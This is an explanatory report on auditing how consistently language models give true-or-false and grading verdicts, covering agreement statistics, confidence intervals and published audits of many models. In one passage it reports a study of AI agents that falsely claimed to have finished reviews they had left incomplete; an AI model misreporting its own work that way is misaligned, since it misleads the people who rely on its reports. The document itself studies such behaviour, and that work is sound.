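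Mustahsan and colleagues computed their ICCs from right-or-wrong marks, which can be misleading. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, GPT-4o with web search was right 6.6% of the time and had an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search was right 44.2% of the time and had an ICC of 0.63. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent, but its marks appear to have differed more often between runs. The total variance of a right-or-wrong mark is the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, or about 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for GPT-5. The ICCs imply that differences between runs made up about 70% of GPT-4o's variance and 37% of GPT-5's. Two runs on the same question would then get different marks about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5. GPT-4o had the lower ICC mainly because it failed almost all the questions, so its results varied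 little from one question to the next.

Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low ICC can mean the tasks are too similar in difficulty, and they recommend reporting the variance between runs alongside it. Unlike the ICC, that variance shows how often a user would see the answer change.

### Gwet's AC1 and what to report

The usual alternative to kappa is the AC1 coefficient, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed for this problem. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement, which for two categories is

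Pₑ = 2s(1 − s)

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's estimate of chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, and it shrinks as one verdict becomes more common. In the example, AC1 is 0.73 when claim 6 is always "false" and 0.80 when it is always "true", so it rises where kappa falls sharply. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 to compare models' decisions about which studies to include in a literature review. In some of those reviews, nearly all the decisions were the same, and a few mistakes would have sharply lowered kappa.

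AC1 has the opposite weakness. If a model ignores the claim and returns "true" at random 90% of the time, its runs agree 82% of the time. Its kappa is 0, as it should be, since the verdicts contain no information about the claims. But its AC1 is 0.78, so an auditor who looked only at AC1 would conclude that the model was fairly reliable.

The two coefficients define chance differently, so neither is a corrected version of the other. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance rather than pick the one that gives the most flattering result. They also recommend reporting the raw agreement, how common each answer is, and at least one other coefficient. Geijer and colleagues similarly suggest using two or more statistics, which they say should point in the same direction. In the example, the statistics point in different directions because of the share of "true"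 verdicts.

Raw agreement is more informative when the auditor splits it by verdict. For each "false" verdict in the table, we can calculate how often another run on the same claim also returned "false". When claim 6 is always "false", the figure is 69%. When claim 6 is always "true", the only "false" verdicts left are the one on claim 4 and the two on claim 5, and the figure drops to 17%. The same calculation for "true" verdicts gives 89% in the first case and 91% in the second. No single coefficient would show that, in the second case, users who ask again can rely on a "true" verdict to repeat but will probably not see a "false" one repeat.

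A sensible minimum for a fact-checking audit is therefore to report the share of "true" verdicts, the share of claims on which all runs agree (with the number of runs), and pairwise agreement, both overall and for each verdict. The audit can add alpha and AC1 for readers who want to compare its results with other research. If the correct answers are known, it should also report accuracy, with separate error rates for true and false claims.

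### AI raters with high agreement and a low correlation

The prevalence problem also appeared in Li and colleagues' study of online discussions. The models scored each message they judged relevant on seven scales, including "respect for groups", which ran from 0 for only negative statements about the people a policy affects to 2 for at least one positive statement. On that scale, Gemma and Gemini gave the same score to 92.6% of messages and were within one point of each other on 99.9%, but the ICC between them was only 0.29.

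Li and colleagues correctly explain that most messages received the same score on this scale, which limits the variance available to a correlation. The low ICC is still meaningful. In a simplified example with 1,000 messages and only two scores, "ordinary" and "exceptional", both models call 907 messages ordinary and 19 exceptional. Each model also calls 37 messages exceptional that the other calls ordinary. They agree on 92.6% of messages and have a correlation of about 0.3, much like the real figures. But they agree on only 19 of the 93 messages that at least one model calls exceptional, which is poor agreement if the researcher wants to find the exceptional messages.

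Agreement with people was worse. On the 89 messages that both Gemma and the human majority considered relevant, their scores for respect matched 73.0% of the time, with an ICC of 0.04. Gemma's three runs matched on 95.0% of messages, with an ICC of 0.76. A researcher who checked only whether Gemma repeated its own scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem with this scale.

The rare verdict is often the important one for a fact-checker. If nearly all the claims users submit are true, the product is valuable because it catches the few that are false.

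### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often judge a coefficient by a fixed standard. Haldar and Hockenmaier, for instance, treat 0.8 as the accepted threshold for good agreement in their study of AI judges. That figure usually comes from Krippendorff, who advised content analysts to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. Content analysts have people turn texts into data, and the threshold was a convention for when those data are good enough to analyse.

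The most common standard for interpreting kappa is a set of labels by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them as slight for values up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. For the ICC, Mustahsan and colleagues use a guideline from clinical research in which values below 0.50 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

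These standards don't transfer automatically to factual verdicts, partly because the same threshold allows different amounts of disagreement on different sets of claims. If half of a model's verdicts are "true", two verdicts drawn at random disagree 50% of the time, and an alpha of 0.8 allows flips in 10% of pairs. If 90% are "true", the same alpha allows flips in only 3.6% of pairs. Zapf and colleagues warn against general cut-offs for this reason, and say that values from different studies may not be comparable.

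The choice of statistic matters just as much. In the example where claim 6 is always "true", the agreement is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale if measured by kappa and "substantial" if measured by AC1. Geijer and colleagues point out that the labels were never meant for AC1. An auditor can also reach a higher band by reporting the reliability of the average over all five runs rather than of a single run. In the original table, this raises the ICC from 0.62 to 0.89 without changing any verdicts. The higher figure is legitimate for a product that combines five runs before it answers, but misleading for one that runs the model once.

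A threshold based on what users experience would be easier to defend. For example, a company that makes a fact-checking product might decide that two people who ask the same question should get opposite verdicts no more than 2% of the time, and so require pairwise agreement of at least 0.98. The 2% is also arbitrary, but everyone can understand it and argue about whether it is low enough. Geijer and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where the same level of agreement may be sufficient for one purpose but not another.

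### Confidence intervals

Six claims are far too few for a real audit, as a confidence interval would show. The usual way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which treats the claims in the audit as a stand-in for all the claims the auditor might have chosen. In the procedure Zapf and colleagues describe, the computer draws N claims at random with replacement from the N in the audit, keeping all the runs for each claim drawn. Some claims therefore appear more than once and others not at all. The computer calculates the statistic for this new set, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and sorts the results. The middle 95% form the interval.

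For the original table, the interval for pairwise agreement runs from 0.63 to 1.00. The interval for kappa runs from about −0.11 to 1.00, which covers nearly the whole range from no reliability to perfect reliability. Kappa's interval is wider because kappa depends heavily on claim 6, the only one with mostly "false" verdicts. About a third of the new sets leave that claim out, and in those sets kappa is close to zero.

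The computer should draw whole claims, not individual verdicts or runs. The 30 verdicts are not independent, because the five runs on a claim share whatever makes that claim easy or hard for the model. Resampling only the runs would show how much the result might change if the auditor re-audited the same six claims. The verdicts on the four unanimous claims would never vary, and the interval would be too narrow to support conclusions about claims in general.

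Related claims also need to stay together. If each true claim has a false partner, a model that gets one wrong may well get the other wrong too, so the computer should draw pairs rather than single claims. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, applied this rule to 180 graded answers to 13 questions by drawing questions rather than answers.

Many programs calculate confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa with a formula that Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows to be invalid for that purpose. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, such intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Krippendorff's bootstrap for alpha, which some widely used add-ons implement, ignores which ratings belong to the same case. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Resampling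 whole cases raised this to nearly 95%, especially with 200 cases.

### A judge that never changes its mind

We may learn nothing about quality from a coefficient, even one that is precise, free of the prevalence problem and well above every threshold. Zhu found in a pilot study that a language model gave identical scores when it graded 20 short answers twice. Because the scores matched, the reliability coefficient was 1.000, however good or bad the grading was.

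Zhu's main argument concerns statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory treats each observed score as a true score plus an error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. One of its statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the questions in a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 needs neither repeated runs nor correct answers, which makes it tempting as a quick check on an AI judge.

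To see what KR-20 measures, Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points it might contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether each point was present, and returned usable output for 180 of the answers. Zhu had built the answers from the points, so the correct decisions were known. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's decisions and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A flawless judge would therefore have scored about the same as the model, so the mediocre-looking 0.52 doesn't show that the model judged poorly.

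The near-tie was partly luck. The model was wrong about 4.72% of the points, and if those errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. It was higher because the errors clustered in certain answers and questions. In simulations, the choice of answers affected KR-20 far more than a realistic number of errors did. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were of similar quality, to 0.68, when they varied widely. Even a doubled error rate could go unnoticed, since a judge that was wrong 10% of the time scored 0.451 on one set of answers and one that was wrong 20% of the time scored 0.457 on a more varied set.

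Reliability coefficients depend on how varied the samples are, which is why kappa and the ICC fall sharply when nearly every verdict is "true". Zhu found one published study that overlooked this and took a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacked the basic ability to act as a judge. Error rates describe Zhu's own model better. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so its main fault was leniency, which no reliability coefficient would have shown.

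An auditor who doesn't know the correct answers can still test such a judge by changing the wording of the question. Suppose a model judges six claims repeatedly. When the question begins "Is it true that ...?", it always returns "true" for claims 1, 2 and 3 and "false" for the rest. When the question begins "Fact-check this statement: ...", it always returns "true" for claims 1, 2 and 6 and "false" for the rest. Agreement within each wording is perfect, with a kappa of 1, but the verdicts match across wordings on only four of the six claims, with a kappa of 0.33. Two users who chose different wordings would get opposite verdicts on a third of the claims, and repeating the question in only one wording would not reveal this.

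Zhu proposes a study of this kind, with 210 answers and three versions of the grading instructions, but has only simulated it. For a simulated judge that never changed its score under a given wording, repeating one wording would have given a reliability of 1.000, while the study with three wordings gave 0.87 on average. Individual simulated studies varied a lot, with 90% of them between 0.67 and 0.99, because three wordings are a very small sample of the possible ones. An auditor can use three wordings to discover that phrasing matters, but needs more to measure how much it matters.

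## How much verdicts vary in tested models

In published audits, some models never contradicted themselves, while others gave both possible answers on half of the questions. These figures depend heavily on which questions the auditors chose and how many times they asked each one. On questions with definite answers, the strongest models of late 2026 are fairly stable. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test about land changes in satellite images, the six leading models gave both right and wrong answers across three runs on 5% to 12% of the questions. One small model from the same year did so on 44%.

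### ChatGPT and 719 business hypotheses

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported audit, used almost the same method as the Danube example. The researchers took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether each was true or false. They marked an answer right if it matched the article's findings. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced both.

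| Result | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong on all ten runs | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Unanimous (sum of the two rows above) | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Split | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Accuracy on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on all ten runs for 86.8% of the study's hypotheses, which is the consistency figure in the paper. It was right all ten times on 73% of them and gave the same wrong verdict all ten times on another 13.9%. Many reports of the study said that ChatGPT was consistent only 73% of the time, probably because Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, said that ChatGPT "consistently estimated only 73% of the statements accurately". That sentence is correct, but it refers only to the hypotheses that the model got right on every run.

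Two users who asked GPT-5 mini about the same randomly chosen hypothesis would have received opposite verdicts between 2.6% and 7.3% of the time. The range depends on how the ten runs split for the 13.2% of hypotheses whose verdicts varied. A nine-to-one split produces opposite verdicts in 9 of the 45 pairs of runs, while a five-to-five split, which Cicek told the university occurred for several hypotheses, produces them in 25.

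Noise was therefore a small part of the model's error. In the error equation, the noise term is half the flip rate, or at most 3.7 percentage points of GPT-5 mini's 20% error rate. Bias accounts for the other 16 points or more. Taking the majority verdict of the ten runs would hardly have helped, because the model was right on four or more runs for only 82.1% of the hypotheses. The errors also persisted from one year to the next. The number of correct runs on each hypothesis in 2024 correlated at 0.77 with the number in 2025.

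Most of the bias was a tendency to answer "true". When an article had not supported its own hypothesis, GPT-5 mini was right 16.4% of the time, far worse than a coin toss.

The paper's adjustment for guessing understates how serious this is. Cicek and colleagues assume that a guesser would be right 50% of the time, so they convert the 80% accuracy into an "effective" accuracy of 60%. But a guesser who always said "true" would have done much better than 50%, because most of the hypotheses were supported. GPT-5 mini was wrong on 83.6% of the unsupported hypotheses, and its errors made up 20% of all verdicts. Even if all those errors were on unsupported hypotheses, such hypotheses could make up only 20 / 83.6, or about 24%, of the total.

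A program that answered "true" to everything would therefore have scored at least 76%. GPT-5 mini scored at most 4 points higher than that, and GPT-3.5 less than 1 point higher. With the same error rates on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, GPT-5 mini would have scored at most 58%.

To calculate these accuracy figures, Cicek and colleagues also treated published findings as the truth. A hypothesis is usually reported as unsupported because the researchers found no statistically significant effect, but their study may have been too small to detect one. A supported hypothesis may fail when someone else repeats the study. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify either kind of finding. Their accuracy scores are best read as measuring how well ChatGPT guessed what an article reported.

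This problem doesn't affect the unanimity figures. However, the paper doesn't state whether each prompt started a new conversation. In 2024, accuracy ranged only from 75% to 78% across the ten positions in the sequence, but chance doesn't easily explain the differences (p = 0.002). If the runs of an identical prompt were independent, accuracy should not depend on position. Either a shared conversation or a change in the product during the test could have caused the pattern.

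### Scientific and political fact-checks

A model can also be perfectly consistent and still miss most of the false claims it is given. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-32B on 84 false claims, each of which cited a real study that didn't support it. They gave the models either the whole study or selected passages, had them answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information", and ran every combination three times at a temperature of 0.1.

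With detailed fact-checking instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on all three runs for every claim. Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional different verdict on any one claim, but such verdicts can't have been common if none appeared across the whole set. However, the model called at most 44.6% of the claims incorrect. Some of its other verdicts may have been "not enough information", which is a less serious failure than endorsing a false claim.

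Changing the instructions affected the verdicts far more than repeating the runs did. When GPT-5 had the full study, it called 32.5% of the claims incorrect with a short prompt and 74.6% with the detailed one. Qwen3-32B had the highest rate, 77.0%, when given selected passages and the detailed prompt. Since all 84 claims were false, a model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%. The test therefore has the opposite weakness to the business study, and can't show whether Qwen3-32B tells false claims from true ones or is just more likely to call any claim incorrect.

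In *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots that search the web (Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat) about common Russian disinformation narratives on the war in Ukraine. They found that the answers varied enough to make a user's exposure to false information partly random. The versions they tested are long out of date.

### Legal questions on which judges disagreed

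*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports much higher rates of disagreement. Its 500 questions are based on US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the three judges dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names. The tested models then had to reason step by step and decide which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times at temperature 0.

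| Model | Questions with both verdicts | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

All three models are now obsolete, and 20 runs uncover more minority verdicts than three or ten would, but comparing the models is still useful. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, yet it agreed with the courts no more often. Neither did much better than chance, which is understandable because the judges had split two to one in these cases.

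A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about free speech, the law allowed a restriction only if it was no more extensive than necessary. Which side a model ruled for depended on whether it decided that the restriction met this standard.

### Models that grade other answers

Researchers have measured repeatability more often in models that grade other models' answers than in models that check facts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions. Each question came with two good replies, and Yagubyan asked 50 times which was better. Both models have since been superseded.

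Yagubyan defines the "flip rate" as the share of trials that did not return the most common verdict for the question. The average was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The flip rate is lower than the rate at which two trials disagree, which is about 24% when 14% of trials return the minority verdict.

Few questions had flip rates near these averages. The median rate was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, and between a quarter and a third of the questions had no flips. But for each model, eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20%, and one reasoning question reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because the models could also declare a tie. Knowledge questions had rates below 5%, but there were only three of them.

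Some of these flips came from the order of the two replies rather than from random sampling. The order changed at random between trials and significantly affected the verdict on 24 of the 29 questions. A model that always preferred the first reply would seem to flip constantly, even though its rule never changed. At temperature 0 the average rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to how the service runs the model, but the order of the replies may have contributed to those too.

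*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, another superseded model, compare 50 pairs of replies ten times at temperature 0, with identical inputs each time. All ten verdicts agreed for 80% of the pairs, and any two runs disagreed 6.4% of the time on average. When the verdicts were added up to find which of the two competing models was better overall, all ten runs picked the same winner. An average over many questions can be very stable even if the individual verdicts vary, and a user who asks about one claim is exposed to that variation.

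A newer judge was more consistent on a different task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents that had not finished a review, according to whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed to have covered everything. It gave the same verdict in all eight runs for 91.1% of the reports. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time.

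### Models released in 2026

*EarthRecord* gives the best comparison of recent models, because 12 of them answered the same 226 questions three times each. The table shows six of these models, with average accuracy calculated from the published counts of right answers.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right on all three runs | Mixed | Wrong on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 85.4% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
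| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.9% | 81.0% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.9% | 81.4% | 4.9% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 41.2% | 36.7% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 18.6% | 44.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31.1% | 19.5% | 23.5% | 57.1% |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the fewest mixed results of all 12 models, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right more often. Sol was wrong on all three runs twice as often as Sonnet, so an auditor who looked only at repeatability would have wrongly ranked Sol higher. Qwen 3.7 Flash also looks more stable than GPT-6 Luna mainly because it got so many questions wrong on every run. The true rate of disagreement is probably somewhat higher than the "mixed" column shows, because a model can give different wrong answers to the same question.

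These questions required models to interpret satellite images, which is harder than reading a sentence and judging whether it is true. The closest recent test with yes-or-no answers concerns moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts after a delay. The answers agreed 97.5% of the time for a Claude Haiku model after four weeks, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after two weeks, and 85.6% for a third model, Luna, after three to 14 days. These figures would include the effects of any updates the providers made in the meantime.

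Google researchers built a benchmark to distinguish being right once from being right every time. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

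On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. A stricter score requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and the related prompts in a family. On this score the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four prompts in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score also combines inconsistency between runs with consistent errors on particular variations. A model that got one of the four variations wrong on every run and the other three right on every run would fail the family without ever contradicting itself on the same prompt. The gap between the two scores is therefore not a flip rate, though it should concern anyone who needs a long series of correct answers.

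Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed in four attempts, and they favored failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person, so the results don't measure how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Models should do better at text-based fact-checking than the headline scores suggest, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

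### When different models disagree

Measuring how much a verdict depends on the choice of model requires putting the same question to several models. Economists, for example, use language models to rate how exposed different occupations are to AI. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models identical descriptions of work tasks and the standard rating instructions. The average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement between them was as low as 57%.

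Yin's summary in IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. It names four models, GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, all now superseded.

The differences between the models' ratings also changed whether an economist would have reported an effect on employment. When the researchers compared exposure with employment in US counties, one model's ratings implied a statistically significant loss of jobs. Another's implied a gain, but that estimate was not significant, so the data don't show that exposure increased employment.

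In a noise audit, this would count mostly as level noise, which repeating the runs would not remove. There is also no answer key, because "exposure" could mean that AI can do part of a job, that it makes workers more productive, or that the job will disappear. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. They also call the method circular, since it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. Models should disagree less about factual claims, which usually have a clearer meaning, but some, such as "coffee is bad for you", are similarly ambiguous.

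### What predicts an unstable verdict

A model's verdicts are most likely to vary on questions of intermediate difficulty, where it has some relevant knowledge but not enough to settle the answer. A model that knows the answer will repeat it, and one that is badly mistaken may repeat its mistake just as reliably. Qwen 3.7 Flash, for example, got 57% of the *EarthRecord* questions wrong every time. For the six leading models, results were mixed on 13.7% of questions that involved mapping, compared with 4.6% of those that they could compute from recorded data.

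Cicek and colleagues report that ChatGPT did best on mediation hypotheses (one thing affects another through a third), averaging 9.3 correct runs out of ten, and worst on moderation hypotheses (the size of an effect depends on something else), averaging 7.4. They conclude that it struggles with conditional reasoning. But a model that usually answers "true" would produce the same pattern if the articles had supported a larger share of their mediation hypotheses than of their moderation hypotheses. The scores also measure accuracy rather than consistency.

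Vague categories also cause splits. In 43 of the 69 reports on which Claude Opus 4.8 gave different verdicts, the disagreement was over whether the report failed to mention a gap or claimed that there was none, which can be a fine distinction. The free speech case is similar, because reasonable people disagree about what is "necessary". *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) compared eight identical runs of a DeepSeek model that answered 44 questions about a research paper. Its answers to factual questions, such as the paper's publication details, had an average similarity of 0.92 (1 means identical), compared with 0.66 for all questions. These scores measure how similar the text is, so some of the variation may be only in the phrasing.

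There is little evidence on whether a fact's obscurity affects how much verdicts vary. None of these audits compared well-known and little-known facts of otherwise similar difficulty. It is plausible that verdicts vary more on facts that rarely appeared in a model's training data, but an auditor would have to test this directly.

More capable models are generally more stable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) asked models to answer surveys as if they were particular people, and repeated each survey 20 times. The intraclass correlation was 0.93 for GPT-5.4, 0.67 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 for the smallest, GPT-5.4-nano. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) repeated judgments five times. The average share of judgments that matched the most common one rose from 0.90 for GPT-5 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, but that difference could be due to chance because there were fewer than 20 items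 for each model.

Larger models are not always more consistent. The lowest correlation in the survey study, 0.52, belonged to DeepSeek 3.2, which is not a small model. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on clinical questions in several wordings and found no clear link between size and consistency. One of them, Gemma 2, was highly consistent but inaccurate.

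Longer reasoning probably helps on some tasks. On a sample of 50 of the legal questions, o1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave both verdicts on 28%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o on the full set, even though o1's temperature was fixed at 1.0 and GPT-4o's was 0. But with only 50 questions, o1's true figure could be anywhere from 16% to 40%, and the two models differed in other ways. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results far more on text and symbolic problems than on images.

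Even good warning signs of an unstable verdict won't transfer fully from one model to another. Only 24 of the 500 legal questions got both verdicts from all three models, compared with about 12 expected by chance if the models wavered independently. The models' stability on the same questions correlated at only 0.12 to 0.18, so knowing that one model wavers on a question is little help in predicting whether another will. Question length made no detectable difference to stability for two of the three models.

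### Consistent medical answers and their explanations

Medical studies have often ignored variation between runs. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) notes that two well-known evaluations of models' medical abilities reported accuracy from only one run. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) examined repeated answers and the reasons models gave for them. It ran each of 150 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing material ten times at a temperature of 0.7.

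| Model | Accuracy | Consistency over ten runs | Same answer after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Consistency here is the share of runs that gave the same answer. None of the six models is among the strongest of late 2026, and GPT-4o-mini is several generations old. In this group, accurate models were generally consistent, and rewording a question changed the answer more often than repeating it did.

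Bolla and colleagues then tested whether the models' explanations were faithful, meaning that the stated reasons determined the answer. Each model named up to five clinical concepts behind its answer, such as a newborn's heart defect. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as a real cause if the answer changed, which happened for only 23.3% of the concepts.

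The more consistent a model's answers to a question were, the fewer of its stated reasons passed. The correlation was −0.47 across 900 model-question pairs and was negative for all six models. For correct answers, 21% of the concepts passed, compared with 40% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut and making up its reasons afterwards.

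The test can produce this result even if removing a concept has no effect. Suppose a model answers A on 60% of runs and B on 40%. If it is asked the same question twice, its answers will differ 48% of the time, so nearly half of its stated reasons would appear to be real causes. A model that always answers A would score zero. Unstable answers therefore raise the faithfulness score by chance, and Bolla and colleagues report no comparison that would correct for this.

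Easy questions can also distort the score. If a patient has five symptoms that all point to the same disease, a good doctor could use all five and still reach the same diagnosis with one missing. Models answer such questions consistently and correctly because the clues are redundant, and they score badly on this test for the same reason. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Their data contain another sign that a model's answers can be stable when its reasons are not. When a model answered the same question ten times, the average overlap between the concepts it named in any two runs was only 0.03 to 0.13, measured as the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. Some of this variation may come from wording, if "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" counted as different concepts. To find out how much the reasons affect the answer, a researcher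 could ask the unchanged question as many times as the altered ones, then subtract the rate at which its answer changes from the rate for the altered questions.

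## When inconsistency is dishonest, unreliable or harmless

In published audits, some models gave opposite verdicts on the same claim, while others gave the same wrong verdict on every run. These faults need different remedies, and some variation isn't a fault. An auditor can tell the cases apart with three tests.

The honesty test compares how confident an answer sounds with how settled the model is on that answer. The reliability test measures how much the verdict a user gets depends on which run they happened to receive. The accuracy test compares the verdict with the correct answer. Only the accuracy test needs an answer key, and only the honesty test needs the full wording of the replies.

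Suppose four models judge the claim that the Danube flows through four national capitals, which is true.

| Case | Replies | Average gap between wording and confidence | Chance that two users get opposite verdicts | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | "This is true" on every run | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Stable and wrong | "This is false" on every run | 0 | 0% | 0% |
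| Split and hedged | "I think this is true, but I'm not sure" on 60% of runs, and the same hedge with "false" on 40% | 0.08 | 48% | 60% |
| Split and asserted flatly | "This is true" on 60% of runs and "This is false" on 40% | 0.48 | 48% | 60% |

The model that is consistently wrong passes two of the three tests but misleads everyone who asks. The two split models are equally reliable and accurate, and differ only in how sure they sound. A hedge gives the user a reason to check elsewhere, but it doesn't make the next user more likely to get the same verdict.

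### Scoring faithful uncertainty

The gaps in the table come from a measure that Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They call an answer faithful if its decisiveness matches the model's intrinsic confidence, and they score both from 0 to 1.

Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to an assertion judging only by the wording of the answer, not by what they know about the subject. A flat statement that the Moon is made of cheese therefore has a decisiveness close to 1. Yona and colleagues used a language model, Gemini Ultra, as the reader. To check its scores, they rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely" and compared the model's scores for them with survey data on the probabilities people attach to those phrases. The two generally agreed.

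The researchers measured intrinsic confidence by asking the model the same question 20 more times and counting how many new answers contradicted the original. If the original answer is that Barack Obama was born in 1961, "August 4, 1961" doesn't contradict it but "1962" does. Confidence is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict the original. Gemini Ultra also judged the contradictions, and on 100 examples the confidence scores based on its judgments correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

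An answer may contain several assertions, so the formula averages the gap over all n of them:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model replies "This is true" to the Danube question, then answers "true" in six of ten further runs. A reader who takes the reply at face value gives the claim a probability of 1. The other four answers contradict the reply, so the model's confidence in it is 0.6. The gap between the two values is 0.4, so the faithfulness is 0.6.

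When the same model replies "This is false", its confidence in that reply is only 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. The average gap over many runs is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is also the chance that two new runs disagree, 2p(1 − p). For a model that always answers without hedging, average faithfulness therefore equals pairwise agreement, and an auditor can calculate it from the verdicts alone.

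When the model hedges, the size of the gap depends on the wording. If readers take "I think so, but I'm not sure" to mean a probability of 0.6, the gap is 0 when the verdict is "true" and 0.2 when it is "false", which gives the average of 0.08 in the table. To close the remaining gap, the model would have to express only 40% confidence whenever it answers "false", which would amount to saying that the claim is probably true.

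The formula also lowers the score for unnecessary hedging. In one of Yona and colleagues' examples, a reply calls Barack Obama an American politician without any hedge but gives 1961 as his year of birth only tentatively. If the model never contradicts either assertion, and readers take the hedge to mean a 0.6 probability, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and the faithfulness of the whole reply is 0.8.

### Averaging across confidence levels

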